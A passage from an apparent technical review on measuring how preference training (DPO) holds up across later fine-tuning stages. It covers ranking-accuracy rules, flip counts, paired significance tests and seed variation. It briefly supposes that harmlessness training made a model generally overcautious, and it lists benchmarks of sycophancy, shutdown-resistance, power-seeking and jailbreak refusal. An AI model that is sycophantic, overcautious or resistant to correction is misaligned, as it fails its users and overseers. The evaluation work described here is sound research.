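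The gaps without normalisation should be treated with some caution. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds that the reference model gives the chosen response. The ideal accuracy should therefore be close to the reference models' accuracy of around 42%, yet the lowest ideal accuracies in the paper are between 67% and 91%. The normalised figures are easier to reconcile with the formula, because the differences between responses per token are small enough for a factor of two to matter. The ideal accuracy also assumes perfect training on the pairs being scored, while the actual models had mostly trained on other data, so part of the gap may be ordinary failure to generalise.

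### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, and recorded which of 1,000 training pairs changed ranking. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but when Pythia reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Its rankings improved substantially only long after it had begun to overfit.

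The reason lies in what the DPO loss measures. For a pair on which the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$, Chen and colleagues show that the trained model ranks it correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If $c$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls to 0.64, which takes little training. In the 40-token example, $c$ is 28, so the loss would have to fall to 0.059. At the baseline checkpoint, the gap has closed by 4 of the 28 points and the loss is 0.51. This is real progress by DPO's standard, but the model is still 24 points short of a correct ranking.

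The push from the loss also weakens as the gap between the two responses widens. Its strength on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is how far the gap has widened since training began. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.057, about a ninth of that, by the time $h$ reaches 28. The pair then adds almost nothing to the average loss, and other pairs have more influence on training. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that in the easy ones the chosen response tended to be clearly better.

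Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe the same problem as a badly placed target. The DPO loss in effect pushes $\beta$ times the model's own gap above a target, which is $\beta$ times the reference model's gap. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the target is negative, and the push weakens while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the target is high, so DPO keeps pushing on a pair that needs no correction.

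SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and requires the length-normalised gap to exceed a fixed positive number. This always gives wrongly ranked pairs a strong training signal, but it does the same for some correctly ranked ones. Deng and colleagues propose a target for the gap that varies by pair and is zero for pairs already ranked correctly.

For most such methods, their analysis treats the sign of the method's own score as equivalent to ranking accuracy. This equivalence does not hold for methods that divide by length. For example, in the 40-token case at the baseline checkpoint, the chosen response has the better average but the worse total. A method trained on length-normalised scores will look better under length-normalised accuracy, and DPO has the same advantage under the reference-relative rule.

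Giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order may not help. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions of DPO that gave more weight to either wrongly or correctly ordered pairs. On chat benchmarks, extra weight on the wrongly ordered pairs gave worse results than plain DPO. Extra weight on the correctly ordered pairs gave better results, raising Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 47.5% to 49.8%. However, the experiment judged the order by the implicit reward, which is the reference-relative rule, so it does not directly test the pairs that Chen and colleagues found DPO unable to correct.

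SFT on the chosen responses alone, which usually precedes DPO, barely raised ranking accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments. DPO therefore starts with most of the wrong rankings and leaves most of them uncorrected.

### Measurements on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 survey on the models of 2025 and 2026. More recent figures each cover a single dataset or a single rule, so it is hard to say how much ranking accuracy has improved. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 results, DPO raised ranking accuracy by total log-probability by only about 2 to 4 points, which suggests that its effect is still modest. The argument about the DPO loss applies to models of any size or age. With a better reference model, the trained model inherits fewer wrong rankings, but those are just as hard to correct.

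*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives a newer example, in which a wide reference-relative margin came almost entirely from suppressing the rejected responses. After DPO, the per-token probability that Qwen3.5-4B gave to rejected responses had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million relative to the reference model, while the probability of the chosen responses stayed near its original level. A model can therefore score very well under this rule without becoming more likely to write anything resembling the chosen responses. In other cases, the probability of the chosen responses falls, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

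### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers more often judge a model by its win rate, which is how often a human or an automatic judge prefers the text it generates to another model's. Ranking accuracy is much easier to compute because it needs no new text or judge. Chen and colleagues tested whether the two measures agree.

One study took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during DPO, had each one answer 500 prompts from the training data, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of the reference model. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at that point, whereas it usually rises when a model overfits.

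In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2. With values of 1.25 or more, which strengthen the tie to the reference model, the two measures moved in the same direction. They speculate that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability a model acquired in pretraining. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so they don't establish how far is too far for other models.

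Chen and colleagues say they use ranking accuracy to study how preference training works and do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. A model could reach high accuracy by learning to classify other people's responses well and still write badly.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, report an extreme case of this with the reference-relative rule. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was not. The model scored the valid cycle higher in 99.3% of the test pairs but could not generate any valid cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

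A model can learn to rank a valid answer correctly and still almost never write it, because a correct ranking requires only a relative change in probability. If the answer had a probability of one in a billion and training makes it a thousand times more likely, its score rises sharply, but the model will still write it only about once in a million attempts.

### Asking the model, or using a separate reward model

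A researcher can also show a model the responses and ask it to judge them. *IPO* (2025) asks the model whether each response is suitable and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as that response's score. The response with the higher score counts as preferred. Smaller models were highly sensitive to the wording of the question.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows the precautions a forced choice needs. It presents every pair in both orders, with randomly drawn letters as labels and in several wordings. It samples answers repeatedly and discards those that name neither option.

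Preference training can make such verdicts much more accurate. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, Qwen3-8B predicted held-out human choices among three options. DPO raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 50.5% in one condition and from 36.5% to 55.8% in another.

A model's verdict on which of two responses is better measures its judgement rather than its probability of writing either one, and the two can change independently. The verdict also depends on the model's ability to follow the question. If fine-tuning on database queries leaves a model unable to answer with a letter, its accuracy as a judge will fall even if the log-probabilities of the two responses have not changed. Researchers who use verdicts to measure drift should therefore also report the share of answers they had to discard.

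A separate reward model often scores responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two on five kinds of unfamiliar data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how each kind of scorer handles changes in wording. They trained both kinds to favour agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each, and then tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models got every paraphrased pair right, while the implicit reward got about 2% right. The implicit reward did worse than guessing because raising the probability of one phrasing can lower the probability of other phrasings that would fit in the same place. A reward model scores the response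 from the network's internal representation, which is similar for sentences with similar meaning. When the subject changed rather than the wording, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did at least as well as the reward model.

The paraphrase result affects how to interpret any drift figure based on a model's probabilities. A held-out pair compares two exact strings of text, so a flip in preference may mean that the model has moved toward a different wording of the same content. Testing paraphrases of the held-out responses would help distinguish this from a change in substance.

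A separate reward model cannot measure drift on fixed pairs of responses, however accurate it is. The language model plays no part in calculating the scores, so they are the same before and after fine-tuning, and the measured drift is always zero. The reward model is informative only when each checkpoint generates new responses for it to score. Those scores, like win rate, measure the quality of what the model writes, but they don't show how it ranks the fixed pairs.

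### Consequences for measuring drift

In the 2024 survey, DPO barely changed Tülu 2's score on AlpacaFarm. The score rose from 41.9% to 42.1% by total log-probability, and from 53.2% to 53.4% with length normalisation. If later fine-tuning had completely undone the DPO stage, the measured drift would have been only 0.2 points under either rule, too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers can check for this in advance by also scoring the model from before preference training.

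Reference-relative accuracy is more sensitive because it measures change from the reference model and counts every pair whose gap has widened. If ties get half credit, a model whose preference training had been completely undone would return to 50%. Relative to that baseline, the 5.6-point fall on Bhandari and colleagues' harmlessness pairs removed about a third of the 17 points gained in the first stage.

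The drawback of this sensitivity is that a gap widening by 0.01 counts as much as one widening by 10, so training that barely changed the model could in principle give 100% accuracy. Publishing the average margin next to the accuracy reveals such a case.

The reference model used for evaluation must also stay the same throughout, even if the one used for training changes between stages. Suppose a third stage of training brings the gap in the 40-token example from −34 to −30. The pair is still wrong when scored against the original reference model, whose gap was −28, but right when scored against the model from the previous stage, because the gap has risen by 4. Both results are valid, but a series that switched from one reference to the other would show a recovery that did not take place. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this by scoring every checkpoint against the original model.

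All three rules use the same few numbers, so a team does not have to choose one before it starts. It can store the total log-probability and token count of every held-out response at each checkpoint, along with the log-probabilities from one fixed reference model. It can then calculate every score in the first table, and the length-normalised log-ratio, without running the models again.

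## Tracking preference change across training stages

A drift figure compares two checkpoints on one set of pairs. When a model goes through several stages with different objectives, researchers can score it on every objective after every stage. The scores show which stage caused a loss and whether a stage changed preferences it was not meant to train.

### A table of stages and objectives

The usual table has a row for each checkpoint and a column for each objective. The table below gives results from Bhandari and colleagues, who trained a model on the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF and then on the harmlessness pairs. They used reference-relative accuracy with the original model as the reference, so that model scores 50%.

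| Checkpoint | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After helpfulness training | 66.1% | 41.1% |
| After harmlessness training | 55.4% | 59.7% |

Harmlessness training removed 10.7 of the 16.1 points that helpfulness training had added. Harmlessness accuracy had already fallen by 8.9 points before harmlessness training began, and it then rose by 18.6. A team that first measured harmlessness at the start of that stage would not have known that 8.9 points of the rise only recovered the earlier loss.

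Longer sequences produce large tables, which researchers condense into a few averages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six alignment tasks in a row, including instruction following, harmlessness and truthfulness. If there are $N$ tasks, $p_{s,t}$ is the performance on task $t$ after stage $s$, and $\bar p_s$ is the average of $p_{s,t}$ over the first $s$ tasks, their three measures are

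$$\mathrm{Last} = \bar p_N, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t<N}\big(p_{N,t} - p_{t,t}\big), \qquad \mathrm{AP} = \frac{\bar p_1 + \dots + \bar p_N}{N}$$

Last is the average performance at the end of training. BWT (backward transfer) is the average change in performance on earlier tasks since the model learned each one. AP is the average performance on the tasks learned so far, calculated at each stage and then averaged over the stages. For the HH-RLHF table, Last is 57.6%, BWT is −10.7 points and AP is 61.8%. The 41.1% isn't included in any of these because all three exclude a task's results from before the model trained on it.

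Li and colleagues evaluate LifeAlign on new answers the model writes, not on preference accuracy. They score each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer and by another language model's verdict. Averaged over these scores, plain sequential training had a BWT of −13.36. LifeAlign, which replays some old data and gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned, had a BWT of 0.91. An older method called L2P had an even higher BWT of 1.85 because it had learned little that it could forget. Its Last score was 18.81, below the 22.34 of plain sequential training.

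The order of the tasks also affects measured retention. Under the language-model judge, a method called CPPO had a BWT of −10.2 in the original order and −5.64 when Li and colleagues reversed it. A method tested in only one order can therefore look much better or worse at retention than it would in another.

### Mean margin

Accuracy treats a narrow preference and a wide one alike. The mean margin averages the size of the preference over all pairs. Bhandari and colleagues compute it as

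$$\bar r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta^{(j)} - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(j)}\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the trained model and the reference model respectively. In the experiment above, helpfulness training brought the mean margin on helpfulness pairs to 0.731. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, the gap had widened by 2.4 on average. A widening of that size makes the chosen response about 11 times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before.

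The mean margin can show that preferences are weakening before accuracy drops. If fine-tuning shrinks every positive margin from 5 to 0.1, accuracy stays the same, but a little more training could reverse many of the rankings.

However, a few pairs with very large margins can dominate the mean. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from 67.3% to 57.4%, while the mean margin on the same pairs rose from 0.622 to 1.230. In a hypothetical set of ten pairs, seven have a margin of 1.5 and three have a margin of −1.4, so accuracy is 70% and the mean is 0.63. After more training, six have a margin of 4 and four have a margin of −3. Accuracy falls to 60%, but the mean rises to 1.2 because the margins grow in both directions.

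Bhandari and colleagues regard the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of lost helpfulness here. That is reasonable if the question is how many preferences the model retained, since a wider margin on one pair does not restore the ranking of another. Also publishing the median margin would show whether the typical pair had improved.

### Flips in both directions

Researchers compare the two checkpoints pair by pair and count the flips in each direction, because accuracy and the mean margin don't show which pairs changed.

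*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this idea to preference training. In software engineering, a regression occurs when an update breaks something that used to work. Zhu and colleagues call the same problem in a language model "update regression", and they call each example that gets worse a "negative flip", a term from image classification. They compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after DPO on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo judged the later answer better for 50.0% of prompts and worse for 32.2%, a decline that the win rate alone would not show.

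These flips concern newly written answers, not the ranking of fixed pairs. During DPO training, Zhu and colleagues instead detect a negative flip when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the starting model, and they add a penalty when this happens. On UltraFeedback, this method reduced negative flips from 39.9% to 31.9%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

The training rule and ranking accuracy can give opposite results for the same pair of responses. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −40 to −42 and that of the rejected response falls from −36 to −45. Under the training rule, this is a negative flip because the chosen response has become less probable, but under ranking accuracy the pair has gone from wrong to right because the chosen response is now more probable than the rejected one.

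In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of multiple-choice questions that a model goes from answering right to answering wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. They keep the two separate because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. Applied to preference pairs, drift is forgetting minus backward transfer.

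Harmon and colleagues evaluated almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and little backward transfer. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, especially about culture and general knowledge, but substantially improved mathematics performance. In an overall average, the gains would have offset some of the losses. Some of the forgetting was due to answer format, because some models trained on code answered with a number when the question asked for a letter. Scoring fixed responses by log-probability avoids that problem.

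Their correction for guessing does not carry over to preference pairs as easily. Two models that guess independently on two-option questions would show 25% forgetting with no change in knowledge. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the forgetting they expect from guessing:

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\mathrm{post}}\big)$$

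where $\bar a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\mathrm{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. For a model that goes from 62% to 59% on preference pairs, with $k = 2$, the formula gives about 16%. If 7% of the pairs had flipped from right to wrong, the corrected forgetting would be zero. But the formula assumes that the model guesses afresh at each test. A model that scores two fixed responses does not guess, and apart from small numerical errors an unchanged copy would rank every pair as before. The correction would therefore erase real changes.

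### Whether a fall is larger than chance

Flip counts also let researchers judge whether a fall in accuracy reflects more than chance in the choice of held-out pairs. For example, the model that ranked 620 of 1,000 pairs correctly before fine-tuning and 590 afterwards might have switched from right to wrong on 70 pairs and from wrong to right on 40.

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
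|---|---|---|
| **Right at baseline** | 550 | 70 |
| **Wrong at baseline** | 40 | 340 |

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The fall of 0.03 is about 1.4 times this error ($z \approx 1.4$). If fine-tuning had made no difference, a fall at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, so most researchers would not count it as evidence of drift.

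This calculation overstates the error because both checkpoints faced the same pairs. A sample with many difficult pairs lowers both accuracies and affects their difference much less. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, which uses only the flips. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right,

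$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{70-40}{\sqrt{110}} \approx 2.9$$

A fair coin tossed 110 times would land heads 70 or more times with a probability of only about 0.3%, so the same 3-point fall is now strong evidence that the later checkpoint is worse on pairs of this kind. The size of the drift is still quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points.

The paired test depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the fall, so the two accuracies alone are not enough to compute it. If 230 pairs had gone from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right, accuracy would again have fallen from 62% to 59%, but $z$ would be only about 1.4. A small $z$ also does not prove that preferences stayed the same. Showing that any drift is below a stated limit requires an equivalence test.

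Many flips alone do not show that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions. One version changed the result on 8.71% of the questions with no measurable loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.03% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command, 1.3% of its results flipped, and changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips come from rounding, because modern systems add numbers at low precision and the order of the additions can vary. On fixed preference pairs, rounding could flip a pair whose two options score almost the same. Scoring the baseline checkpoint twice would show how often this happens.

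Tracking more objectives also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to decline by chance. With ten independent objectives and no real change, the probability that at least one shows a significant decline at the 5% level is about 40%. Kübler and colleagues describe several ways to combine results. One adds up the flips from all the tasks, which works well if the model has declined on every task. Another takes the task with the strongest sign of decline and uses simulation to estimate how often one as strong would occur by chance. The second method suits preference training better when a stage may, for example, harm safety but improve helpfulness.

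### Why training must be repeated

The paired test compares two particular checkpoints, so it does not show whether repeating the same fine-tuning would cause the same drift. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determines the order of the training examples and the initial values of a LoRA adapter. With a different seed, the same data and settings produce a different model.

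Variation between training seeds can exceed the sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning benchmark. The 7.7-point range was larger than both the sampling error (±3.4 points) and every effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

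Preference accuracy may well vary less. In the run that scored 68.7%, the model omitted the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, which cannot happen when a researcher scores fixed responses. Still, the experiment shows that a single run cannot establish how much results vary.

To measure how much drift varies between training runs, a team can start from one baseline checkpoint, repeat the later fine-tuning with several seeds and calculate drift for each run. Suppose three runs give drifts of 3.0, 0.5 and 4.0 points. The average is 2.5, but with only three runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about −2 to 7. The 3.0-point drift might have been clearly significant in a paired test on that run alone, but the three runs are not enough to tell whether this fine-tuning causes drift on average. If the claim is about DPO followed by fine-tuning in general, the DPO stage also needs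 to be repeated with several seeds.

Seeds also affect which pairs flip. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but any two models disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. If preference pairs behave similarly, some pairs that flip in one run will not flip in the next. A researcher who wants to know what kind of preference a dataset damages should look for pairs that flip under most seeds.

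### Eight runs of sequential DPO

Bhandari and colleagues used most of these measures together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders, for a total of eight runs. Each stage was one pass of DPO over the data. Every evaluation used the original model as the reference.

The datasets were chosen to represent different relationships between objectives. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness come from different kinds of prompt. HelpSteer2 has separate ratings of verbosity and coherence, which were used to build pairs of responses that differed by at least one point on the relevant scale. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contain a refusal and a plainly unsafe answer, so the training signal is very strong. UltraFeedback supplied two compatible objectives, instruction following and honesty.

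The table follows the objective that the model learned first. It gives accuracy and mean margin before and after training on the other objective.

| Training order | Accuracy on earlier objective | Mean margin on earlier objective |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.731 → 0.228 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.925 → 0.707 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.048 → 3.776 |
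| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.925 → 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.622 → 1.230 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.071 → 16.930 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.195 → 15.114 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.331 → 13.114 |

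Accuracy on the earlier objective fell in five runs, but always stayed above the original model's 50%. It barely changed on the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness pairs and rose in both UltraFeedback runs. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that sequential DPO does not cause uniform forgetting, and that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their training signals are and which comes first.

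The paper does not give flip counts, so a reader cannot run the paired test. The calculation for separate samples is usually too cautious, but it still gives $z$ values between 2.6 and 4.9 for the five falls. The two UltraFeedback gains have values of only 1.5 and 0.9. Their mean margins grew substantially, so the later stage strengthened these preferences on average, but the gains in accuracy could be due to chance in which pairs were chosen.

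Training on one objective can also harm another that the model has not yet trained on. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training alone reduced accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from 50% to 38.1%. A check for contradictory labels would not have predicted this drop, because no pair in one training set appeared with its labels reversed in the other, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped. The model may have learned a general caution that made fuller answers less probable, though the experiments do not test this explanation.

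### Change by starting confidence

To see where the changes were concentrated, Bhandari and colleagues divided the held-out pairs into quartiles by their margin after the first stage. Here they used a different margin, the gap in mean log-probability per token, with no reference model. They calculated how far the average margin in each quartile fell during the second stage. In the table, a positive number is a fall and a negative number is a rise.

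| Earlier objective, then later objective | Lowest quartile | Second | Third | Highest quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | −0.000 | +0.044 | +0.030 | +0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | +0.011 | −0.005 | −0.016 | −0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | −0.035 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.019 |
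| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | −0.017 | +0.000 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.032 | −0.055 | −0.084 | −0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty | −0.106 | −0.104 | −0.240 | −0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following | −0.019 | −0.048 | −0.234 | −1.027 |

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the widest helpfulness margins shrank the most, whereas on UltraFeedback the widest margins grew the most. Bhandari and colleagues infer that later training affects some preferences more than others, and that whether it weakens or strengthens the most confident ones depends on how the objectives are related.

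Two simpler effects could produce part of this pattern. First, if training multiplied every margin by the same factor, the widest margins would change most in absolute terms, without any selection. The second effect is regression to the mean. A pair can land in the highest quartile partly because one run happened to give it an unusually wide margin. Such pairs tend to fall back after more training, while those in the lowest quartile tend to rise. The margins in the coherence results on HelpSteer2 moved in exactly this way. Sorting the pairs by their margins in a run with another seed would remove this bias. Regression to the mean cannot explain the UltraFeedback results, where the widest margins grew further.

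Bhandari and colleagues describe the pairs in the lowest quartile as hard or low-confidence, but a strongly negative margin means that the model clearly favours the rejected response. The least certain pairs have margins near zero and may lie in a different quartile.

The quartile table and the accuracy results sometimes differ because they use different scoring rules. After coherence training, accuracy on the verbosity pairs fell by 6.0 points, and their mean margin relative to the original model also fell, but the per-token margin rose on 60.9% of these pairs. Length is a likely reason, since the chosen response is usually the longer one.

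### Gradients and what they show

One possible cause of the losses is direct conflict, where the same weight changes that help the later objective harm the earlier one. To test for this, Bhandari and colleagues compared gradients at intervals during the second stage. A gradient lists how much the training loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each time, they computed one gradient for the current objective and one for the earlier objective on a fixed batch of pairs, then measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 means the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 means they are at right angles, and +1 means they point in the same direction.

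The average cosines lay between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, or angles between 88.4° and 90.4°. The change in the adapter's weights was also nearly perpendicular to the weights left by the first stage. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that direct opposition is not the main cause. They suggest that the cause may instead be indirect movement of the weights, an imbalance between strong and weak training signals, or the absence of the earlier data. They call the evidence suggestive and do not claim that it establishes a cause.

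A cosine near zero is weak evidence against conflict, however. To a first approximation, a small training step of size $\eta$ along the current objective's gradient changes the earlier objective's loss by

$$-\eta\; g_{\mathrm{earlier}} \cdot g_{\mathrm{current}}$$

so even a slightly negative cosine raises the earlier loss a little, and each HH-RLHF stage had about 281 steps. If the earlier loss ends up higher, the weights must on balance have moved in directions that raise it. The measurements show that such movement was a small part of each gradient sampled, but they cannot show that it was too small to matter. Gradients from small batches are also noisy, which pushes the cosine toward zero.

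The result for the adapter's weights is weaker still. LoRA starts one of its two matrices at zero and the other at random values. If the experiments kept their software library's default settings, the random values alone would give the adapter, treated as one vector, a length of about 48.9. The lengths recorded after the first stage were between 48.8 and 49.4. The comparison was therefore mostly between the second stage's changes and random starting values, and the angle between those would be near 90° even if the second stage had undone much of what the first had learned. Multiplying the two matrices and comparing the resulting weight changes would avoid this problem. Bhandari and colleagues mention that option but note that it needs a lot of memory for a model of this size.

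All eight runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model, one seed and LoRA, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another seed or with training that updates every weight. The link to objective relationships rests on only four datasets, which also differ in size, subject and labelling. The drop in helpfulness accuracy after harmlessness training is the best-supported loss because it appears on two datasets, at 10.7 points on HH-RLHF and 9.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

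## Fine-tuning on ordinary domain data

Benign domain adaptation is fine-tuning on ordinary task data that nobody selected to oppose the model's earlier preferences. Examples include solved mathematics problems, medical exam questions and working computer programs. "Benign" describes only the data, so benign adaptation can still damage a model. If the term covered only harmless training runs, benign data would cause no drift by definition.

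Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that adapting a model to a user's task or preferred style can compromise its safety. Some benign datasets contain target responses that resemble ones raters rejected. For example, a team might fine-tune a model on trivia questions with one-word answers, chosen because they are correct. If the earlier preference data favoured full explanations, the new training works against that preference.

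### How harmless data can change preferences

A language model has no separate weights for mathematics and for manners, so an update that makes a worked solution more probable also changes the model's outputs on unrelated prompts. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, give a formula for this side effect. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the average KL divergence between the old and new model on a set $R$ of unrelated prompts is approximately

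$$D_R \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F_R\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F_R$ describes how strongly the outputs on those prompts respond to movement of the weights in each direction. Two updates of equal length can therefore change those outputs by very different amounts. In a simulation, Jung and colleagues made movement in one direction cause 25 times as much drift as equal movement in another. Methods that chose training data for the new task alone caused a lot of drift when the task required movement mostly in the more sensitive direction, but drift was not a problem when the task lay in the less sensitive one.

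The same quantity limits how much worse the model's writing can get. On average over the prompts, the probability of any set of unwanted outputs can rise by at most $\sqrt{D_R/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points. The divergence does not limit changes in preference accuracy in this way, because a particular held-out response may have a probability of $e^{-60}$, and the model could reverse the order of two such responses with almost no effect on the divergence.

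New data can also teach a different style or length. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of stopping after each sentence, and fine-tuning on short answers raises this to 30%. Each continuation then lowers a response's log-probability by an additional 0.31. A chosen response of six sentences continues five times, while a rejected response of two sentences continues once. Both gain equally from the more probable stop at the end, so the gap moves by about 1.2 in favour of the shorter response. Ranking accuracy now counts as wrong every such pair in which the chosen response had led by less than 1.2, although only the model's tendency to stop has changed.

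A third possibility is that fine-tuning may return a model toward its pretrained behavior. In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed that language models are "elastic", meaning that each training dataset influences the model in proportion to the dataset's size. Because pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, further training of almost any kind would tend to undo the alignment first. If so, preference accuracy should fall back toward its level before preference training.

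### Mathematics and code in four models

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, by Elcock, Shen and colleagues, covers far more kinds of behaviour than most studies of benign adaptation. The researchers took four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two Qwen and two Llama, and fine-tuned each on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and separately on TACO, a set of programming problems.

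They compared SFT on reference solutions with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their RLVR setup, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a program checked them. Training then raised the probability of the solutions that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the others. A weak KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. Both methods updated all the weights.

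The benchmarks cover 15 aspects of alignment in six domains. Some score text that the model writes, and others compare the log-probabilities of fixed answers.

| Domain | What the benchmarks test | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | Written answers |
| Factuality | Truthfulness, hallucination | Mostly written answers |
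| Stance stability | Consistency of stated beliefs; sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence | Written answers for consistency, log-probabilities for sycophancy |
| Social harm | Toxicity, bias and stereotyping | Log-probabilities |
| Controllability | Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, short-sighted pursuit of reward, coordination with other AI systems | Log-probabilities |
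| Instructability | Following explicit instructions about format and content | Written answers |

Elcock and colleagues used an equivalence test called TOST ("two one-sided tests") to establish which metrics had stayed the same. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a rise that large. A metric that passes both tests counts as equivalent to the baseline. The remaining metrics count as shifted if the data establish a change, and as indeterminate if the data are too noisy to decide.

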